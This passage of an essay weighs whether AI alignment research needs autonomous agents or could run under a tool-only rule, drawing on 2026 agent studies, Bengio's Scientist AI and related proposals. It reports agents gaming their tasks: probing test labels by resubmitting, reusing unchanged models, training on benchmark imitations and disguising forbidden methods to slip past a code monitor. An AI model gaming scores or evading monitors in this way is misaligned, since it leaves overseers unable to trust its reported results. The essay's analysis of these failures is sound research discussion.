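Carlsmith isn't convinced that alignment research needs AIs with long-term goals. The field's aim is distant, but each AI that contributes to it could have a much more limited task. Developers could reward it for work that a supervisor approves of now, regardless of what happens years later. He also questions whether an AI needs to know much about its own situation to study, say, the inner workings of another model. And he thinks people may be able to build AIs that have some of the ingredients of dangerous agency without the rest.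 He considers these possibilities worth pursuing but doesn't claim to have shown that short-sighted systems would be enough.

Leike had told Filan more confidently that long-run goals were "not needed at all". A model could read a finished paper and suggest the next experiment, which requires getting only the next few thousand tokens right. Writing the code and looking at the results would be separate tasks. A general recipe could then join these small tasks into a research project.

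Filan saw a tension between this and the aim of automating 99.9 per cent of alignment research, since much of the difficulty is working out what the whole project needs. A researcher needs the big picture to decide what to do next. Leike answered that developers could describe the big picture in the model's instructions. They could still train the model on whether each suggestion looked good to a human, without waiting years to see how the project turned out. He admitted it was very unclear whether this training could match training on final results in the long run, but he was willing to accept a less capable model if he could trust it.

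This seems like a reasonable answer to Filan, at least for projects where a human can recognise a good next step. But it does more to reduce the risk of scheming than to satisfy a tool-only rule. If a program linked 1,000 short tasks over two days with no human involved, none of the parts would have a long-term goal, but the whole system would probably be strong in autonomy by Aguirre's definition. Conversely, an AI with ambitious long-term goals that had to ask permission for everything would be weak in autonomy, but few people would find it reassuring.

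### How approvals limit the speed-up

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives a way to estimate what approvals cost. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does that share k times as fast as a human, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

1 − p is the share of the work that humans still do at their usual speed. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If AI does half the work, for example, the job can go at most twice as fast, however fast the AI is.

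*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies the formula to a paper that would take a human 100 hours. If the AI does all the work almost instantly and a human spends one hour reading and evaluating the result, then p is 0.99 and researchers can produce papers about 100 times as fast. (The hour of review is new work, not part of the original 100 hours, but the arithmetic comes out the same.) If the AI is only 100 times as fast as a human (k = 100), it also needs about an hour, and the speed-up falls to about 50.

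Now suppose the human has to approve 20 steps at 15 minutes each, which takes 5 hours, and also spends 20 hours choosing the question, interpreting the results and judging the conclusion. The human work then totals 25 hours, so p is 0.75 and the greatest possible speed-up is 4. Making the AI ten times faster, by raising k from 10 to 100, increases the speed-up only from 3.1 to 3.9.

It would be easy to blame the approvals for the whole difference between 100 and 4, but most of it comes from the 20 hours of judgement:

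| Human work on a 100-hour paper | Human hours | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One final review | 1 | 100 |
| One final review and 20 approvals | 6 | About 17 |
| 20 hours of judgement | 20 | 5 |
| 20 hours of judgement and 20 approvals | 25 | 4 |

If people still have to do a lot of the thinking, the approvals only reduce the speed-up from 5 times to 4. If the AI can do nearly everything else, the same approvals reduce it from 100 times to about 17. Requiring approval for each step therefore loses more of the speed-up as the AI gets better. Present research is probably closer to the first case, given how often OpenAI's researchers still have to intervene in longer tasks. A tool-only rule might slow alignment research fairly little today but a great deal in a few years.

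Leike writes that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research, but he doesn't give a figure. If the fraction were 5 per cent, people could keep making all of those decisions, and automating the rest could still make the research up to 20 times as fast.

The formula leaves out time spent waiting for the human. If the human answered each of the 20 requests the next morning, the paper would take at least 20 working days, while a person working alone would finish a 100-hour paper in 12.5. Agents can make up for the delay by working on many papers at once, so that the human always has something to approve, but this doesn't help if each paper depends on the one before.

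Carlsmith suggests that humans monitor the work without holding it up. This would remove most of the waiting but not the hours of review. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) estimates that if AI made development 30 times as fast, keeping up could take 30 times as many hours of human review, or more. That might be manageable, because researchers who gave up all their other work would have 3 hours and 20 minutes to review each paper that would have taken them 100 hours to produce without AI.

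*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap by introducing more errors and raising the stakes, but it could also narrow it if AI helps people review. With good enough help, 3 hours and 20 minutes might be plenty. Otherwise, reviewers would fall behind or approve work they hadn't understood.

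No plausible amount of help would be enough for the most ambitious version of the plan. Leike once spoke of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even 1,000 years a week is a speed-up of 52,000 times, which would leave a human about seven seconds for each paper that now takes 100 hours of work. People couldn't meaningfully review research at that speed, so the AI would need very high autonomy. It wouldn't need that much autonomy to do research at 4 or even 17 times the present speed.

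### Would tools become agents anyway?

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people who use only tool AIs will lose to people who use agents. His first reason is economic and follows from Amdahl's law. A share-trading firm that keeps humans in the loop, for example, will be slower than rivals that don't. People may also become little use as checkers. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, he writes, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

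His other reason, which is more interesting for research, is that he thinks agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps with learning and thinking. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to try next, while a tool can only use what it is given.

Researchers learn much faster when each experiment builds on the last. Suppose an alignment researcher mixes bad examples into a model's training data and wants to find the share at which the model starts to lie, to within a thousandth of the range. If she tests shares at random, she needs about 1,000 experiments. If she can choose each share after seeing the last result, she can halve the remaining range every time and needs only about ten. Gwern cites a result for a toy problem of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to get the error down to ε can fall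 from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Real experiments are noisier, and the gain is usually smaller.

However, the gain comes from choosing experiments well, and the AI can do that even if a human has to approve each choice. Ten approvals of 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours, and the researcher would still avoid about 990 experiments. Approval would make the method impractical only if the search took thousands of rounds, as it might when an agent adjusts many settings at once.

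Gwern also uses "action" much more broadly than a tool-only rule would. He includes a neural network's choice of which parts of a sentence to concentrate on, and a training program's choice of how large a correction to make. These happen inside the computer. Ordinary language models such as GPT-4 already rely on some of them, and Aguirre still considers GPT-4 weak in autonomy. So a good part of Gwern's evidence supports designs that the rule would permit. The evidence against the rule concerns choosing experiments and acting on the results, especially over long sequences. His example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that had never appeared in human games. Nobody could have approved those moves one by one, but nobody needed to, because a bad move in a practice game does no harm.

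Gwern offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool. It can therefore match any tool when actions don't help and beat it when they do. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for exploration to pay off. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

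For alignment research, the proof has a more serious gap. It shows that an agent can get a better score, which helps only if the score measures what people want. Alignment researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that for very capable systems. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal more effectively may do worse by human standards than a tool that leaves the decision to someone else.

Leike gave Filan a reason to think the economic argument is weaker here too. A safer but less capable chatbot may lose customers, but an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to the people who built it, so they can tolerate a fair amount of inefficiency. This is convincing as far as customers are concerned, but alignment research still has to keep up with research that makes AI more capable. If a company let its capabilities agents run all night while its alignment agents waited for permission,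 alignment research would fall behind, though a tool-only rule would at least make both kinds of agent wait.

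## What autonomous AI systems have achieved in alignment research

Researchers working with Anthropic ran two studies in 2026 in which AI agents worked on alignment problems for days without human supervision. In both, the agents got better results than human researchers, which is good evidence that autonomous agents can do useful alignment research. But the researchers had picked problems on which a computer could score every attempt. They also didn't test whether the agents would have done worse if a person had approved each experiment, so the studies are only weak evidence that the agents needed their autonomy.

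### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that are smarter than they are, and some of their corrections will be wrong. Researchers simulate this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision, by using a weak model to train a stronger one, and they look for ways to make the stronger model outperform the weaker one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of AI agents.

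The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model saw two replies from a chatbot and predicted which one people would prefer. The teacher labelled a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and the agents had to find the best way to train the student with those labels. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace and scored each attempt by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

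PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

All three terms are accuracies on test examples, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60 per cent right, the ceiling is 80 per cent and a new method brings the student to 75 per cent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days, sharing findings and code with each other, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

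One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student agrees. It then combines this estimate with the student's guess to produce a corrected label. The student trains on the corrected labels, its new predictions improve the estimates, and the process repeats.

The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 when the models judged answers to maths problems, but only 0.47 when they judged computer code. The code score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made the student model worse on code.

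The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model's score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that they extracted the larger model's opinions too crudely for the method to work. This was a single trial of a second-tier method, and nobody has shown whether the agents' best ideas work on large models.

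The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test example, resubmit everything and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found.

### Ten known faults

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the task of reducing ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and a tendency to make things up. They called their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later described the failures in the title as "well-characterized", which is more accurate. They chose small target models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that clearly had the fault in question.

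For each fault, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods. Five more agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, which the agent then posted for the others to build on.

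The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A model that started at 0.6 on a benchmark and reached 0.9 had closed 75 per cent of the gap. For each fault, the researchers took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if a model fails to improve on even one of them.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

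*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that models became worse at following detailed instructions after the fixes in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods passed the study's capability check because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary therefore slightly overstates the result when it says the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities.

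For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human method on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't see how their methods performed and revise them, while the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts.

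In Anthropic's results on deception, the size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on whether average or best methods are compared. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers' methods closed 20 per cent on average. Yet the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Both of these methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The agent's main addition was to train on pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model learned to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

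The study also included an early test of bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is a much better result on a large model than the April trial produced, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that supplied the final score, which probably inflated the result.

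After the main runs, another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent), and the researchers excluded these. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden method to get it past the code monitor.

### What humans still decided

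The agents had a lot of freedom in both studies, but only within a problem that humans had set up for them:

| Decision | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Research problem | Humans | Humans |
| Score and test data | Humans | Humans |
| Each agent's starting direction | Humans, as a vague hint | Agents, after the literature review |
| Training method | Agents | Agents |
| Training data | Humans | Agents, within set rules |
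| Next experiment | Agents | Agents |
| Permission to train | Not required | AI monitor, using rules that humans wrote |
| Further tests of the best methods | Humans | Humans |

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human played in the April study. Agents given these directions scored more than four times the human baseline, while agents without them soon converged on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the baseline. But human ideas didn't help the agents in the August study, perhaps because the literature review had already given them plenty to work with.

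Clark's remark leaves out the score, which was probably the most important human contribution. In one test for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12 per cent on a third, so it did very little to help the model resist prompt injection in general.

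The researchers also had to anticipate ways agents could score well without making a model safer. In a separate week-long run, agents tried to fix ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring version got 48 points out of 100, but it failed the researchers' checks because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 22. Without a check for refusals, the top result would have been a much less useful model.

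Agents aren't yet good at designing evaluations themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the tests that Meta's agent designed without human direction. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, now that agents can come up with ideas and test them cheaply.

### What a tool-only rule would have stopped

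Both teams of agents would probably fall into Aguirre's RT-3 tier, like the unattended agent team discussed earlier, so Anthropic would have needed a licence for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The rule would have had little effect on the small target models, the scoring programs or the benchmarks. Its effect on the literature review is less clear. A narrow search tool could have found the papers, but the four agents also wrote instructions for reproducing each method, which such a tool probably couldn't have done.

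At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 minutes each, all 1,601 training runs in the experiments would have used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of Aguirre's compute limit. However, Aguirre also counts the compute that went into Opus 4.8, which would make up nearly all of the total.

The rule would most clearly have stopped the loop in which agents spent days choosing an experiment, running it and using the result to choose the next one. Adding a human to this loop would have been fairly easy in the August study, because every method already had to wait for the AI monitor's approval and came with a short paper that a person could read. A human review of 15 minutes for each of the 1,601 methods would have taken about 400 hours in total and cost about $60,000 at the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers.

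The timing would have been harder to manage than the cost. In a 48-hour run with 150 methods, a human reviewer would have been busy for about 47 minutes of every hour, day and night. The researchers could have hired people to work in shifts or let the run take a week.

The agents might also have tried fewer methods without losing much. For two of the ten faults, the researchers used Petri to audit four methods each from different parts of the ranking, on a scale where 10 is the worst behaviour. A mid-ranked method lowered the untrained model's deception score from 7.5 to 5.4, while the top method lowered it only to 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top method lowered it to 2.1. Across all ten faults, the agents reached about 80 per cent of their final benchmark score in the first quarter of a run. The audit sample is small, but it suggests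 that a slower, human-approved search could have found much of the same improvement.

### The missing comparison

The two studies do not establish that the agents outperformed humans because of their autonomy, since the two sides differed in too many other ways. The agents tried far more methods, and in the August study only the agents could learn from their results. Neither study included a team in which humans approved the agents' work.

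In some early trials, Wen and colleagues compared agents that had to follow a fixed workflow with agents that had none. The workflow required an agent to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, test it, train the model and analyse the results, in that order. Agents that followed it did worse. The others behaved more like expert researchers, running a small experiment to check a doubtful assumption before they committed to full training. This is evidence against rigid procedures but not against human approval, since a human who has to approve experiments can approve a small one first. The researchers didn't confirm the result at full scale.

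Two experiments outside Anthropic found that human involvement helped, although neither tested step-by-step approval. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Meta's agent was designing a benchmark that asked other agents to repair faulty training code. After five rounds it was making little progress, so the researchers continued the run in two ways. Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which its own model scored 88 out of 100. With three instructions from a human, such as to make the task last several hours, it produced one on which the model scored 64. Lower scores are better because they mean a harder benchmark. However, this was only one run, and the human contributed ideas as well as permission.

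Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had agents carry out complete social science studies with and without human supervision, using the same model. In the supervised version, a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Critical failures occurred in 16 per cent of the supervised studies and 72 per cent of the unsupervised ones. But the supervised version also used fixed programs to prepare the data and calculate the statistics, while the unsupervised agents wrote their own. In a further 80 runs, the human decisions and the fixed programs each appeared to help. A strict tool-only rule might require far more than three approvals per study.

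As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question for alignment research. It could reuse the August set-up, with the same model, benchmarks, AI monitor and computing budget in four versions:

- The agents work freely.
- A human accepts or rejects each method before training, but gives no advice.
- A human approves every step, including small corrections to the code and restarts after a crash.
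- Each method waits as long as a human review would take, and then goes ahead automatically.

The last version would separate the delay caused by waiting for approval from the effect of human judgement. The researchers should compare the versions after the same number of hours and again after the same number of methods. If the agents with human approval fell behind only when compared by hours, autonomy would be saving time but not producing better ideas. A laboratory could then compensate for the rule by adding reviewers or waiting longer. If they also fell behind when compared by methods, people would be rejecting good ideas or disrupting the way the agents work, and a tool-only rule would make the research worse as well as slower.

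Each version would need many runs, because the August researchers found that identical runs could differ by more than the effects they were trying to measure. To test the value of human ideas, they used 30 runs for each side of the comparison. With 150 methods per run and 15 minutes per review, 30 runs of the second version would take 1,125 hours of human work and cost about $170,000. Approving every step would cost far more, so the researchers might have to try that version on a single fault.

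### Research without a score

Even this experiment would cover only problems that have a measurable score. Anthropic says it chose the April problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would also take days, and researchers couldn't run 150 in a weekend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

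Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions without a score, taken from two unpublished papers. They gave each question to an agent built on Opus 4.8 and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. One question, about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, is close to alignment research. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra money for computing.

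The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The persona paper's reviewer did find one result interesting, about when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

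The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers is a very small sample. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. The results still contrast sharply with the August study, in which the same model beat experienced researchers when it had a score to improve.

More autonomy wouldn't have fixed what went wrong. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration, but it settled on an approach after five hours and ignored its other ideas. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewer later made, but the agent responded by adding caveats to its paper instead of changing its approach. It finished with almost two thirds of its budget for running the model unused. If a human had needed to approve the approach at the five-hour mark, they might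 have sent the agent back to its other ideas with more than five days left.

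## Whether permitted tools could do the research instead

AI tools permitted under a tool-only rule could probably do a good deal of alignment research, especially the work that people find slow. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where OpenAI published hundreds of new results in October 2026, most of which its model had found by responding to a single prompt. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, and most claims about whether an AI system is safe can't be written as proofs. People would still have to choose the questions, and a tool-only rule would also require them to step in between experiments.

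### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, attributes much of the danger of advanced AI to agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" without agency, which would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

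The design has two parts: a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose an alignment team notices that a model flatters its users more after its latest round of training. With invented numbers, a Scientist AI would investigate roughly like this:

1. The world model generates two theories. Either human raters rewarded flattering answers (A), or a new data set contained a lot of flattery (B).
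2. Each theory gets a starting probability, say 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.
3. The team trains a version without the new data, and it flatters users just as much. This result had a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true.
4. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of A: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.93.
5. The team asks whether new instructions for the raters would reduce the flattery. If the chance is 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B, the inference machine answers 0.93 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.1, or about 0.75.

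The answer is 75 per cent rather than 80 because theory B still has some weight. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would be overconfident, a fault that Bengio and colleagues particularly want to avoid. Real questions have too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would learn to approximate the calculation.

The same probabilities can help the team choose experiments. Before step 3, the uncertainty between A and B was about 0.97 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Training the second version would remove about 0.51 bits on average, because A and B imply very different results. An experiment that would probably turn out the same way under both theories would remove almost none of it. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientists can turn predictions into experimental designs, and so can make discoveries without agents trained by trial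 and reward.

To keep the system from developing goals, developers would train it towards a fixed target, the correct probabilities given the data. Events after an answer would not affect its training, so it would have no reason to give answers that change them. It could also predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist. Otherwise, an election forecast might sway voters and come true as a result.

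Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training target has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. But they offer a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and getting close may take a very large amount. The paper is a research plan, so it doesn't show how well a working system would do.

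Bengio and colleagues see safety research as one of the main uses of a Scientist AI. It could check the actions that an AI agent proposes and block dangerous ones. It could also help people build superintelligent AI. They consider it particularly dangerous to use agents for that job, as the bootstrapping plan would.

### Separate services and steered models

Eric Drexler suggested in 2019 that AI could automate research without any one system directing it. Research and development already consists of separate tasks, each with a product, a budget and a deadline. An AI service could be superhuman at one task, deliver the product and stop. Some services could develop better services, so AI could improve quickly without a single agent planning the whole process.

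In an alignment laboratory, one service might turn a written description of deception into a benchmark. Others would produce training data, train a model and report its scores, and people would decide what to request next. This arrangement is close to the composite systems that Aguirre would permit.

Since 2019, developers have mostly built general models instead of narrow services, and a single model can now do all of these tasks. Drexler adapted his proposal to language models in 2023. Some models would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would make the decisions. But this gives up some of the safety of narrow services, because a general model in a narrow role still has all its other abilities.

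In 2023, Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus proposed "cyborgism", in which the human never hands a task over to the model. They wanted to use base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. A researcher writes the start of an argument and the model produces several continuations. She picks one, edits it, and asks for more, or goes back and tries a different branch. With four continuations at each of ten steps, she reads 40 passages and picks one of about a million possible texts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

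The human provides the aim and the judgement, and the model suggests ideas she might not have had. It's hard to use a powerful model with much less autonomy than this, but the work can't go faster than she can read. Kees and Janus also recognised that the method might help people make AI more capable as much as it helped them make AI safe.

### Would weak tools help with the hardest part?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is sceptical about how much such tools can achieve. He accepted in 2023 that "weak" AI could help with alignment research in the way that a search engine does, but argued that the gain is limited because most of the important thinking still has to go through a human. Google search is very useful, but it didn't make research 100 times as fast. Wentworth thought weak AI could plausibly double the speed of research, or perhaps, optimistically, increase it five- or tenfold.

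Wentworth thought the hardest part of the research was understanding the problem well enough to know what a solution would have to look like. A researcher might start with a vague idea, such as that an AI should be honest, and need a mathematical definition that still captures the idea when a very capable system is looking for loopholes. A model can suggest 1,000 definitions, but nearly all will fail for reasons an expert already knows, and somebody has to find the few that don't. He also thought that most people who planned to build tools for alignment researchers hadn't done enough of the research to know what would help.

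A supporter of cyborgism could reply that even a bad suggestion is sometimes useful, because people tend to keep thinking in the direction they started in and an odd suggestion can change that direction. The definition someone needs may also already exist in another field. One group of alignment researchers worked out a good deal of mathematics from scratch and later learned that some of it was already part of the theory of imprecise probability. A tool that spotted the match early could have saved them a lot of work.

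The tools have also improved a lot since 2023. When a model proves a conjecture that experts couldn't, a human no longer does the important thinking and may contribute little more than the question. Wentworth's argument still applies to finding the right question and the right definitions. The October results fit this quite well. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the papers in his own field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant.

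If Wentworth's optimistic figure is right, a tenfold gain would be very valuable, since it would turn 20 years of research into two. Whether two years is quick enough depends on how fast everyone else progresses.

### When an oracle becomes an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, as they could other question-answering models. A person could ask it how to achieve some goal, follow the advice, report what happened and ask again. They treat this as misuse, and their example is a dangerous new weapon. But it is also a fair description of ordinary research:

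1. Ask which experiment would be most informative.
2. Run it.
3. Add the result to the data.
4. Go back to step 1.

A researcher who does steps 2 to 4 herself is using the model as a tool. If she wrote a short program to do those steps instead, she could leave for the weekend and return to 300 finished experiments. The model would be the same, but the model and program together would be highly autonomous by Aguirre's definition. Drexler's services would be too, if a program passed work from one to the next.

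One could reply that this loop is still safer than an ordinary agent because of its objective. In the August study at Anthropic, a few agents that had to raise a benchmark score trained their models on imitations of the benchmark. A loop that only looks for the cause of a fault would gain nothing from doing this, because its objective doesn't favor one theory over another.

This reply has some force, but seeking information can still cause harm. Bengio and colleagues themselves list knowledge and control of one's surroundings among the things that help with almost any goal. A loop that always chose the most informative experiment could choose ones that use more computers, need more access or put people at risk, so it would need limits on which experiments it could run.

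Bengio and colleagues would provide those limits with a guardrail. A Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold set by people. The threshold has to be very low if the loop runs for long. The August agents made 1,601 attempts. If each attempt had carried a risk just under a threshold of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful event would have been about 15 per cent. The guardrail may also share the mistakes of the model it checks if both learned from the same data.

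The simplest solution is to leave a human at step 2, although that would slow down long series of short experiments. An oracle can therefore help a great deal under a tool-only rule, but if researchers use it to run experiments unattended, it no longer counts as a tool.

### What one prompt produced

OpenAI's October release shows how far a model can get when it only has to produce an answer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 papers into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems.

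Some of these results are major advances. The fastest known method in theory for multiplying two n × n matrices, which is most of what computers do when they run AI models, took about n^2.37 steps for large n. One of the papers reduces the exponent to 2.25, although its method isn't yet faster in practice.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by thezvi, quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that each result used, on average, roughly as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

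So "one prompt" can mean hours of work with no human involved. The figure measures compute, not elapsed time, and seems to cover only the successes. If all 4,000 attempts used as much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The model spent a large part of the effort checking its own work, thezvi notes.

Other recent projects in mathematics needed much longer runs:

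| Project | Work by AI | Known human part |
|---|---|---|
| October results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute per result, on average | One prompt for nearly every paper; editing of at least one |
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the behaviour of fluids | 88 hours to find the solution, 17 to formalise and check it | Choice of the problem |
| Computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Occasional high-level guidance |

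The Navier–Stokes times come from Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, that project used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in compute. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Anthropic's agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems while working on Fermat's Last Theorem. Both projects look much more like the work of unattended agent teams than like a researcher consulting a tool.

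Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model, rather than people, came up with some of the October problems, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

The October results count against premise 2, at least for the mathematical part of alignment research. A researcher who poses a problem and reads the proof a few hours later is using an oracle, however long the model thinks. The model also doesn't have to act on the outside world. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

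A regulator might still object that OpenAI's model is general and easy to turn into an agent. The company could respond by offering a version that only does mathematics, and nothing in the October results suggests that the model needed to be able to send emails.

### Why proof helps alignment only partly

Mathematicians can use AI's work without trusting the AI because Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can check it. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. No human could read it all, but Lean's checker accepted it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The checker is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a faulty proof that passes one version because of a bug is unlikely to pass the others.

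Buzzard has listed four things to ask about any proof that somebody has "checked in Lean", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*:

- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. As recently as December 2025, Rute (2025) complained in the Lean community's chat that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for proofs from an untrustworthy source, such as an AI. For the Riemann proof, however, a separate tool confirmed that the code proved the intended statement, and all the checkers accepted the proof. The statement itself was easy because Lean's shared library already had a one-line definition of the hypothesis, which Alpöge hadn't written.

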